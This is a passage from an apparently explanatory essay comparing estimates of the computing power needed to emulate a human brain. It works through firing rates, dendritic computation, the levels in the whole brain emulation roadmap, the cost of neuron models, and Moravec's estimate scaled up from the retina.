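The evidence is thinner outside the cortex, which contains less than a fifth of the brain's neurons. Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum, are one known exception to the pattern of mostly silent cells. The formula also requires the average firing rate over synapses, which is higher than the average over neurons if neurons that fire more often have more connections. Neither problem seems likely to raise the estimated mean back to 100 Hz, given how much energy spikes use.

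A recent preprint shows how much the choice of rate can matter. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, put the brain's computing power at between 86 petaFLOPS and 1.72 exaFLOPS, which is 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They treat each spike as the result of adding up the neuron's synaptic inputs, which takes one addition fewer than there are synapses, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP. They then multiply by 86 billion neurons and by the maximum firing rate. After each spike there is a short period in which a neuron cannot fire again, and they set the maximum at 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second on that basis:

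low end: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 1,000 × 1,000 = 8.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

high end: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 10,000 × 2,000 = 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

With a mean rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz instead, the same inputs give 8.6 × 10¹² to 8.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This nearly matches Carlsmith's range for one FLOP per event, so the rate accounts for nearly all of the difference.

No brain could come near the result that Ma and Guo describe as a maximum. Every neuron would have to fire three to six times as fast as the fast-firing human neurons that Wang and colleagues tested could sustain. That is at least 75 times the mean rate at which the brain would use more energy than the whole body does.

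The peak rate does approximate the computing power needed for one kind of simulation. A time-stepped program that updates every synapse each millisecond performs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second for a whole brain, however few spikes arrive. The mean rate gives how much an event-driven program needs. Some simulators combine the two methods by updating neurons at every step and synapses only when a spike reaches them, and Carlsmith budgets operations the same way.

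Ma and Guo's abstract gives a still higher figure, 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which they derive from the brain's storage capacity rather than its spikes. They estimate that capacity at about 7.5 exabytes and assume the brain processes all of it every 50 milliseconds. But the capacity estimate depends on neurons registering timing differences as small as the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Spikes last about a millisecond and their timing is noisy, so the FLOP/s figure deserves very little weight.

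| Estimate | Synapses | Mean or assumed rate (Hz) | Operations per event | Total per second | Total at 0.1 to 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas, 1996 | 10¹³ | 10 | 1/64 | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
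| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5 | about 50 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ to 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Ma and Guo, 2025 | 8.6 × 10¹³ to 8.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1 | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ | 8.6 × 10¹² to 8.6 × 10¹⁴ |

### Computation in the dendrites

When estimates use the same rate, most of the remaining disagreement is about how much computation a neuron performs on its inputs. The simplest models treat dendrites as wires that carry every input to the cell body, where the inputs add up. Real dendrites contain ion channels that can produce spikes within the dendrite, so the combined effect of two inputs on the same branch can be quite different from the sum of their separate effects.

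These local spikes are common. Carlsmith cites measurements in living animals by Moore and colleagues (2017), who found five times as many spikes in dendrites as in cell bodies during deep sleep, and ten times as many while the animals explored. Moore and colleagues suggest that dendritic spikes might account for most of the energy neural tissue uses. Energy is scarce in the brain, so the spikes presumably do something useful.

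Dendrites can also perform operations that a single artificial neuron cannot. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025), a review, describes dendrites in which one input can trigger a local spike but several at once block it, so the dendrite can respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. An artificial neuron, which adds its weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold, cannot do this, but a network of three can, using perhaps a dozen operations. The variety of operations that dendrites perform is therefore poor evidence of how much computation they need.

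The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers made a very high estimate in 2015, about 10²¹ FLOP/s, by treating each neuron as a small convolutional network. Such networks, common in image recognition, slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across their input. In Dettmers's model, almost all the computation happens in the cerebellum, mainly in its 100 million Purkinje cells. He assumes that each of these cells has 100,000 synapses and a filter that spans 1,000 dendrites, 10 branches per dendrite and 5 time steps, which makes 50,000 weights. Over 5 time steps, the synapses provide 500,000 inputs. If each pass multiplies every input by every weight, it takes 2.5 × 10¹⁰ multiplications per cell, or 2.5 × 10¹⁸ for all the Purkinje cells. At 200 passes a second, with one addition for each multiplication, the total is about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

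The weak step is the assumption that every input interacts with every weight. In a real dendrite, an input mixes with others on its branch and then with any signals that join it on the way to the cell body, but it does not interact separately with thousands of other branches.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, made this into a general argument about cost, which Carlsmith reports. Suppose each branch adds up its own inputs and transforms the sum in some nonlinear way, for instance by letting it through only above a threshold. Because the branches form a tree, there cannot be more of these transformations than there are inputs. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition costs 1 FLOP and a nonlinear transformation costs 10:

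no dendrites: 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP

ten branches: 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The branches add 11% to the computation required. Even with one transformation for every input, the extra computation would be only about 11 times the original. Spikes that travel back up the dendrites complicate the argument, and one of the experts Carlsmith consulted rejected it, though several others were sympathetic.

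But the argument assumes a baseline model that processes every synapse at every time step, while Carlsmith's estimate counts only synapses where a spike arrives. At 1 Hz, a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives one spike per millisecond on average, which takes 1 FLOP to process. Recalculating 100 branches every millisecond at 11 FLOP each raises the total to about 1,100 FLOP per millisecond, more than a thousand times as much. For 10¹¹ neurons this comes to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of his range. The range therefore covers a hundred branches per neuron updated a thousand times a second, but not several thousand branches at that rate.

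Fewer than a hundred operations per synaptic event may be enough to reproduce a neuron's output. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues showed that a two-layer network, with one layer for the dendritic branches and one for the cell body, accounted for 94% of the variation in a detailed model neuron's output, compared with 82% for a single-layer network. Ujfalussy and colleagues used more lifelike inputs in a 2018 study and accounted for more than 90% of the variation in a model neuron's voltage with a single nonlinear transformation for the entire dendritic tree. Both studies approximated computer models of neurons, which may leave out something important.

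### A deep network to imitate one neuron

David Beniaguev and colleagues produced the best-known evidence that imitating a neuron takes a lot of computation, in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, which Carlsmith discusses in its 2020 preprint form. They started with a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex. Pyramidal neurons are the main type of cortical cell that sends signals over long distances, and layer 5 contains some of the largest. The researchers fed the model random spikes at its synapses and trained artificial networks to predict its response.

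A convolutional network with seven layers and 128 channels (parallel filters) per layer predicted the model neuron's spikes to the millisecond with a score of 0.9911, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the voltage of the cell body. Much of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, a type of synaptic channel that opens fully only when the voltage around it is already raised, so the effect of each input depends on what has just happened nearby. After Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

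For each millisecond of simulated time, the large network multiplies and adds this many pairs of numbers:

first layer: 1,278 synapses × 35 time steps × 128 channels ≈ 5.7 million

other six layers: 6 × 128 channels × 35 time steps × 128 channels ≈ 3.4 million

Carlsmith rounds the sum to 10 million multiply-add pairs per millisecond. Each pair takes two FLOP, so the network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to imitate one neuron in real time. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

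This estimate overstates the computation needed for a whole brain in at least two ways. First, it treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, although most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with about four dendrites each. Counting only the 16 billion cortical neurons lowers the total to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Second, most of the first layer's computation is for synapses where no spike has arrived. If a program skipped those synapses, the first layer would need very little computation, but the other six would still need 3.4 million multiplications per millisecond. With both corrections, the total is about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, still a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's range.

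A smaller network would make a bigger difference, and Carlsmith's first reply is that one may exist. Beniaguev and colleagues agree. They call the size of their network an upper bound, and they released their data so that others could look for a smaller one. Carlsmith also points out that their target was demanding, because they tried to predict both the voltage and the exact timing of each spike. If the brain relies on how often neurons fire over tens of milliseconds, a cruder imitation would be enough.

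Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether the exact timing of spikes matters. Some senses depend on it, including the hearing of barn owls, which locate sounds from very small differences in timing. Other evidence suggests that much of what brains do does not depend on individual spikes. Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman found that changing a single spike in a large simulated network completely reorganised its firing within half a second, yet real brains keep working even though noise constantly shifts their spikes. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts but not all.

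Carlsmith also discounted the result because it was new, unpublished and, as far as he knew, the only one of its kind. The paper has since appeared in *Neuron* (2021), and research on dendrites now cites it, including *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026). The 2026 paper is relevant because the experiment used random inputs, and dendrites respond most nonlinearly when several inputs arrive close together in place and time. If learning groups related synapses together, a living neuron may make more use of its dendrites than one that receives random spikes.

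His remaining objection is that the computation needed to predict something differs from the computation it performs. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but the hurricane could not do the supercomputer's other work. A neuron may likewise be hard to imitate because of biological details that add nothing to the brain's abilities. The objection has force when the goal is to match the brain's performance on tasks, but an emulation has to reproduce the neuron's behaviour whether or not it is useful, unless researchers can show that a particular detail makes no difference.

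Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to train a real pyramidal neuron to do something that normally takes a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. The result could help settle the matter. Christiano was very sceptical that one neuron could do it. Carlsmith says success would be very strong evidence for the higher estimates. Failure would be weaker evidence against them, because the experimenters might have chosen the wrong task or the wrong way to train the cell.

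### Newer evidence on single neurons

Work from 2025 and 2026 has strengthened the case that neurons can be imitated with less computation. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) models the cell body with ordinary equations for its voltage and uses a small neural network to supply the current arriving from the dendrites. This hybrid closely matched the voltage of a fully detailed model of a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus, and it required only moderately more computation than simulating the cell body alone. The cell-body model without the network did not match the detailed neuron, so the dendrites did matter, but reproducing their effect on the cell body took fairly little computation.

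This suggests that the size of Beniaguev's network partly reflects how he built it. His network had to learn everything about the neuron from examples, including how a membrane charges and discharges, while the hybrid model starts with the equations for that process. The result does not show that Beniaguev's neuron is equally easy to imitate, because it is a different type of cell and the researchers tested it differently.

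Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, used recordings of real neurons instead. He modeled each neuron's firing as depending on each of the other neurons separately, ignoring any effect of particular combinations. This model is mathematically the same as a simple artificial neuron. It explained most of the variability in the neurons' activity across several species and brain regions. Lynn concludes that simple artificial models describe most neurons despite their complicated biology.

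His result is about neurons at work in a brain, so it is more relevant than experiments that inject current into a cell in a dish. But a statistical description of firing can be accurate most of the time and still miss what matters. Carlsmith compares this to predicting a conversation from its common sounds, changes in volume and pauses between speakers. Those predictions could be quite accurate without producing one meaningful sentence. If dendrites respond to combinations of inputs only on rare but important occasions, a model that ignores combinations would still explain most of the activity.

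*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) restates the case for complex neurons in terms of structure. A pyramidal neuron has one set of dendrites near the cell body and another that extends far from it, and inputs to the two sets can remain partly separate until they affect the neuron's output. An artificial neuron that adds all its inputs together loses this separation. In Amodei's kind of model, keeping two groups of inputs separate takes two branches and adds only about 22 FLOP per time step. Estimates near 10²¹ FLOP/s hold only if a neuron's branches interact in ways that a small set of such groups cannot reproduce.

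## How the estimate grows with biological detail

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out most of the chemistry inside neurons, and the designers of an emulation must decide how much of it to include. A more detailed emulation has more quantities to update. It also needs shorter time steps, because smaller things tend to change faster. These increases multiply, and the resulting estimates range from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

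### When a program can ignore small details

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) says a simulation can leave out fine detail when a system has scale separation, meaning that processes of very different size or speed are nearly independent. The simulation can then predict the large, slow processes without following the small, fast ones. Software that imitates an old computer, for example, has to reproduce what happens to each bit but can ignore the currents in the transistors. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation. Small eddies affect large ones, so a simulation can't predict the large ones exactly without including the small ones.

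Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has at least one such gap somewhere between single atoms and the whole organ. It might be at the synapse, where a simple rule for signal strength could replace the chemistry that produces it, or lower down, where concentrations could replace individual molecules. They conclude that whole brain emulation is infeasible if there is no such gap.

Very small events can have large effects in a brain. Stimulating a single neuron, for example, can change an animal's decision about what it senses. But an emulation does not have to reproduce every such event. The brain is noisy and probably chaotic, so even a perfect copy would soon diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that the emulation stay within the range of behaviour expected from the original under the same noise.

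### From averaged activity to single molecules

The roadmap has eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala proposed at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. For eight of them, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time. They multiply the number of things the program updates by the operations per update and the updates per second.

| Level | What the program updates | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s in the roadmap |
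|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Neuron populations | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolites | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteins | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ quantities | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Locations of complexes | 10²¹ quantities | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
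| 10. Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

Level 1 treats the brain as a few hundred modules, and level 2 treats it as about 100,000 connected regions. Neither has an estimate, because the computing power required depends on what each module or region computes. Level 11, which includes quantum interactions, has no estimate either.

A population model groups the neurons into 10⁸ populations of about a thousand and stores the average activity of each instead of individual spikes. It requires 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in total, which matches Carlsmith's central figure only by coincidence, because he counts spikes at individual synapses.

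The spiking model includes every neuron and synapse. Each has its own state variables, which are quantities the program stores from one step to the next, such as a neuron's voltage or a synapse's strength. The roadmap's inputs for this level multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, although its printed total is 10¹⁸.

At the electrophysiology level, the program divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments, pieces of the cell small enough that the voltage is roughly the same throughout. Each compartment has about ten state variables, including its voltage, the state of its ion channels and its ion concentrations. The program updates these variables every 0.1 milliseconds, about the time an ion channel takes to open.

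The next levels divide the brain into 10¹⁶ smaller compartments and track the chemistry in each. Level 6 tracks 100 metabolites per compartment, and level 7 tracks 1,000 proteins and metabolites. Level 8 allows ten states for each protein. Level 9 raises this to 100 states or locations and shortens the time step to a microsecond. The single-molecule model tracks the position and velocity of every molecule in steps of a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds).

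The estimate grows by 28 powers of ten between the population model and the single-molecule model. Shorter time steps account for 13 of them, more things to update for 12, and more operations per update for 3.

A program that used a different time step for each process could need much less computing power than the table lists. The level 6 figure is for a program that updates all 10¹⁸ concentrations every 0.1 milliseconds. But Sandberg and Bostrom say elsewhere that most of the body's metabolites change over seconds or longer, and that gene expression takes minutes to hours. Updating the metabolites ten times a second would take 10²² FLOP/s, no more than the electrophysiology does. Some chemical processes in neurons take less than a millisecond and would still need short steps, so the saving would be smaller than this.

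The figure for spiking neurons has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the program updates every synapse every millisecond. Sandberg and Bostrom also quote a formula, from a 2007 review of simulators by Brette and colleagues, for a program that updates neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrives:

operations per simulated second = (u × N / dt) + (p × F × N × s)

Here u is the number of operations to update one neuron, N is the number of neurons, dt is the time step, p is the number of operations per synaptic event, F is the firing rate and s is the number of synapses per neuron. With 10¹¹ neurons, steps of 0.1 milliseconds, 10,000 synapses per neuron and a firing rate of 1 Hz, the neuron term is 10¹⁵u and the synapse term is 10¹⁵p. At five operations per neuron update and one per synaptic event, the total is 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of the figure in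 the table. The table's figure is right only if synapses change between spikes in ways that the program cannot compute when the next spike arrives.

In an informal poll at the workshop, participants roughly agreed that emulation would require levels 4 to 6, which the roadmap's table puts at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that some elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, but that most of an emulation could run at levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics. Fiala thought that capturing what distinguishes one person's brain from another would take at least a spiking model, and that reproducing the computation done by ion channels and proteins would probably take level 6 or below. The respondents were a small group of invited experts in 2007, and none had a working emulation to test their beliefs against.

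### The cost of one neuron

The simplest spiking model in common use, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, has only one state variable, the voltage. At each step, the program lets the voltage leak towards its resting value, adds the input and checks whether the result has reached the threshold. If it has, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, counts four operations and one comparison per one-millisecond step.

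The 1952 Hodgkin–Huxley model describes how ion channels produce the spike. It has one equation for the voltage and three for the opening and closing of the sodium and potassium channels. A simulation has to trace the shape of each spike, so it takes steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Izhikevich counts each exponential function as ten operations and gets a total of 120 per step, or 1,200 per simulated millisecond.

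| Model of the neuron | Operations per simulated millisecond | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 5 × 10³ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Izhikevich's two-variable model | 13 | 1.3 × 10⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 1 compartment | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 5 compartments | 6,000 | 6 × 10⁶ | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 10,000 compartments | 12,000,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

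Replacing the integrate-and-fire equation with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations multiplies the computation by 240, and dividing the neuron into 10,000 compartments multiplies it by another 10,000, so the neuron's shape adds more to the estimate than its ion channels do. Simulating all the compartments takes 1.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, close to the 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for Beniaguev's deep network.

The number of compartments depends on how quickly voltage fades along a dendrite. In a simple cable, a voltage V₀ applied at one point falls with distance x as

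V(x) = V₀ e^(−x/λ)

where λ, the length constant, is typically 2 to 5 millimetres. Over a twentieth of that length, the voltage falls by about 5%. Modellers usually make compartments a tenth to a twentieth of λ, or 100 to 200 micrometres at the lower value, but where branches are close together they need pieces of 10 micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom take the number of synapses as a rough guide to the number of compartments. Their 10¹⁵ compartments correspond to the top of the usual range for synapses, so 10¹⁴ would be equally defensible and would lower the total tenfold.

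Izhikevich's count also shows that two of the roadmap's figures are inconsistent. The table of levels lists 10³ operations per millisecond for each compartment, which would give 10²¹ FLOP/s for the electrophysiology level. The printed 10²² follows only if each compartment needs 10³ operations per 0.1-millisecond step. An appendix lists 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the same 10¹⁵ compartments, but this figure should be 1.2 × 10²¹, because the appendix treats 1,200 operations per millisecond as 1,200 per second.

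The models that need the least computation may also leave out too much. Izhikevich calls integrate-and-fire one of the worst models to use in simulations, because it cannot fire in bursts or respond with a delay, as many cortical neurons do. He recommends his own model, which reproduces all 20 of the firing behaviours he lists with about a ninetieth of the computation that Hodgkin–Huxley needs.

Skocik and Long dispute that saving in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*. They simulated regular spiking in all three models with three numerical methods and worked out how short the time steps had to be for an accurate solution. Integrate-and-fire still needed the fewest computations, but Izhikevich's model needed about as many as Hodgkin–Huxley. Counting operations per step can mislead when the models need steps of different lengths. For instance, if Izhikevich's model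 needed steps of 0.01 milliseconds, its 13 operations per step would become 1,300 per millisecond, slightly more than his figure for Hodgkin–Huxley. The amount of computation needed for accuracy also varies with the neuron's firing rate and the length of time simulated, according to *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected*.

None of these counts includes the synapses, which can account for most of the computation in a real simulation. In 2006, Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 22 million Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, each with six compartments and about 500 synapses. Their supercomputer had a nominal capacity of 1.15 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second. At full capacity, it would have performed 3.1 × 10⁹ operations per neuron for each simulated second, over 400 times the 7.2 million that Izhikevich's count gives for six compartments.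 Most of the computation went into the synapses. Programs also rarely use a machine's full nominal capacity, so the actual number of operations was probably well below 3.1 × 10⁹.

### A 2025 estimate with five compartments

Zanichelli and colleagues assume much simpler neurons than the roadmap's electrophysiology level does. Their two scenarios model every neuron either as a point neuron, which has a single voltage and no shape, or with five compartments. They estimate that a mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. Their total for the mouse brain, about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, is consistent with that per-neuron range.

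If human neurons each needed the same computing power, 86 billion of them would need 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The upper figure is about 1/3,500 of the 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for neurons with 10,000 compartments. Using five compartments instead of 10,000 lowers the estimate by a factor of 2,000, and the rest of the difference comes from slightly less computation per compartment and fewer neurons.

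The choice between a few compartments and thousands therefore affects the estimate more than most other inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2006 review by Herz and colleagues, which concluded that models with few compartments can perform most of the computations known to matter biologically, except perhaps some that depend on nonlinear effects in the dendrites. Small networks and hybrid models have also imitated detailed neurons successfully, which favours fewer compartments. But those studies measured how well a model predicts one cell's output, and small errors in each cell could add up across a network.

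### What an emulation may leave out

Researchers also disagree about whether an emulation needs to include several processes that most models of spiking neurons omit. Including some of them would probably require many more FLOP/s.

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond to other signals. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation will probably have to model all their interactions, because these chemicals affect mood, consciousness, learning and perception, and can switch a network from one pattern of firing to another. Researchers knew of more than 200 in 2008 and were still discovering more. Carlsmith leaves them out because their signals are slow and imprecise compared with spikes.

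That slowness also makes them relatively cheap to simulate. Simulations suggest that dopamine released at one synapse remains detectable up to 20 micrometres away and has a half-life of about 100 milliseconds. A program could divide the brain into cubes 10 micrometres wide and track the concentrations in each. A brain of 1.4 litres contains 1.4 × 10¹² of these cubes. (The roadmap gives 1.4 × 10¹⁸, which is the number of cubes a tenth of a micrometre wide.) With 200 chemicals, ten operations per update and 100 updates a second, the cost is

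1.4 × 10¹² × 200 × 10 × 100 = 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

This is less than a third of the roadmap's figure for spiking neurons, though it leaves out the chemicals' effects on each cell. Learning those effects for every chemical and every type of neuron would be much harder than running the calculation.

Glia might process information alongside neurons, since they respond to neuromodulators, pass waves of calcium to one another, and release chemicals that excite or inhibit nearby neurons. But their activity may serve mainly to regulate the local supply of energy and oxygen. Sandberg and Bostrom rate glia only as a possible requirement. Including them in detail could increase memory tenfold or more, but it might add little computation because their calcium levels change over seconds. If glia had ten times as many compartments as neurons, and the program updated them 10 times a second instead of the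 10,000 used for neurons, with the same computation per update, they would add only 1% to the total computation.

Gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells, seem to be relatively rare in mammals, which favours leaving them out, but they do occur in the retina and in several parts of the brain. Including them makes event-driven simulation require much more computation, because two neurons joined by a gap junction affect each other's voltage all the time and the program cannot skip from one spike to the next. The junctions are also hard to find. They are about 2 nanometres wide, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, while researchers who map wiring usually aim for a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres.

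Researchers disagree about how closely an emulation must model plasticity. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation whose synapses never changed would be severely confused and unable to form lasting memories. The simplest learning rules store only the synapse's current strength. Others use the timing of spikes, and the most detailed track more than 30 substances. About 200 kinds of molecule take part in changing a synapse, but many may perform the same few functions, which would make the chemistry more reliable without adding to what it computes. Sandberg and Bostrom think a few state variables per synapse would probably cover most of the observed changes. They leave open whether an emulation also needs the full chemistry.

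The detail an emulation needs also depends on how long it has to run. New neurons take more than a week to affect the brain, so an emulation that runs for a few days could ignore them. Many of the connections between neurons last for months, but some appear or disappear within hours or days. An emulation meant to run and keep learning for years would have to include these changes. They would make the program more complex but, according to Sandberg and Bostrom, add little computation compared with simulating neural activity.

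A few theorists argue for far more detail. In 2006, Tuszynski estimated 10²⁸ FLOP/s by assuming that the brain computes with microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their structure. Others have proposed that microtubules perform quantum computations. Sandberg and Bostrom object that if the parts inside neurons could compute so much, a large brain with many energy-hungry neurons would seem unnecessary. They also cite Tegmark's calculation that quantum states in neurons would break down within 10⁻¹³ seconds, about ten billion times too fast to affect neural activity. Supporters reply that some mechanism might protect these states for longer, but nobody has found evidence that the brain uses them, or a mental ability that ordinary computation cannot explain.

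### Experiments on small animals

Zanichelli and colleagues propose studying the worm *C. elegans*, larval zebrafish and the fruit fly to find out which details matter. Researchers would record the activity of an animal's neurons, then map the wiring and identify important molecules in the same animal. They could build a very detailed model from these data, then remove one process at a time. If the model predicted the animal's neural activity and behaviour equally well without glia, for example, that would be evidence that an emulation of that animal could omit them.

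Researchers could test far more detail in a small nervous system than in a human brain, because fewer neurons need less computing power. At the 2025 estimate's computing power per neuron, a fruit fly's 140,000 neurons need at most 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and the worm's 302 need about 10⁹. The roadmap's estimate for a human brain model with metabolites is 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Scaled down to the worm, that is 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which today's largest supercomputers can reach.

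Testing the models would take more than recordings of the animal's normal activity. Many different sets of synaptic strengths can produce the same activity, so a model without glia might fit the recordings only because its synaptic strengths were wrong. Researchers can rule out many of these false fits by stimulating one neuron and recording how others respond. They can do this with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that light can switch them on or off in milliseconds. A fair comparison would use some of these experiments to fit the models and the rest to test their predictions.

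Existing models offer some support for leaving out biological detail. Most omit neuromodulation, yet models of the whole fly brain have correctly predicted neural responses involved in feeding and grooming. These behaviours are short and specific, so the results are weak evidence about learning over days or changes of state such as hunger and sleep, where neuromodulators are likely to matter most.

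A full test is not yet possible even in these animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best recordings cover about 80% of the larval zebrafish brain and half of the worm's neurons. Most capture only 1 to 30 images per second, which is too slow to show individual spikes. Validated sensors exist for only 12 to 15 of the hundreds of neuromodulators and related signalling molecules.

Findings from small animals may also fail to apply to people. The worm uses protons as a signal in its defecation rhythm, and nobody knows whether human brains do anything similar. A fly might not need some dendritic process that human pyramidal cells depend on. The same tests would be much harder in mammals, because even the largest mouse recordings cover only about 1% of the brain's neurons.

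## Estimates from the retina, energy use and signal traffic

Researchers don't yet know how much biological detail matters, so some have tried to estimate the brain's computing power without deciding what each neuron or synapse does. They start from a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, from the brain's energy supply, or from the number of signals that neurons send one another. Carlsmith calls these the functional, limit and communication methods.

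### Moravec's calculation from the retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects light, partly processes the image and sends the result to the rest of the brain along the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina because researchers understood it unusually well and because robot vision programs already did similar work.

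Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, treats each fibre as reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second:

10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

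The brain's volume is about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec puts at 100,000 times the retina's. Multiplying his estimate for the retina by this ratio gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. In a later version, which the Foresight Institute quotes and Carlsmith dates to 2008, he used mass instead. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times as heavy as the retina's 0.02 grams of processing circuitry, and he rounded the result to the same 10¹⁴.

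This is a task-matching estimate. It allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each of 100 billion neurons, which Moravec says is probably too few to simulate a neuron that can fire 1,000 precisely timed spikes per second. He instead had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Moravec checked this estimate against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialised chips did the work of a general-purpose machine running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check adds little support, because nobody has measured that fraction, and a third or a three-thousandth would be hard to rule out.

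### How to scale up from the retina

Moravec's multiplier depends on the size of the retina, and his figures for it are not quite consistent. He describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. That is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, so the brain would be at least 30,000 times larger. Sarpeshkar, whom Carlsmith cites, gives the retina an area of 2,500 square millimetres and an average thickness of 0.16 millimetres. Its volume would then be 0.4 cubic centimetres and the brain only 3,750 times larger, which lowers Moravec's estimate to about 4 × 10¹² instructions per second.

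It is also unclear whether volume is the right thing to compare. Moravec preferred volume and mass to the number of neurons because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg objected that retinal and brain tissue have different structures and constraints, and preferred to count neurons. The retina has about 100 million, so the brain has roughly a thousand times as many, or closer to ten thousand times as many without the retina's light-sensing cells.

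Scaling by synapses gives the largest multiplier, 100,000 to a million, based on Sarpeshkar's estimate that the retina has about a billion synapses. This probably overstates the brain's computation, because some neurons early in the visual system release neurotransmitter continuously, in amounts that follow their voltage, while the average synapse elsewhere is idle most of the time. Energy use is perhaps the best of these multipliers, because it reflects both the amount of tissue and how active it is. The brain uses about 4,000 times as much energy as the retina, though the retina uses some of its energy to detect light.

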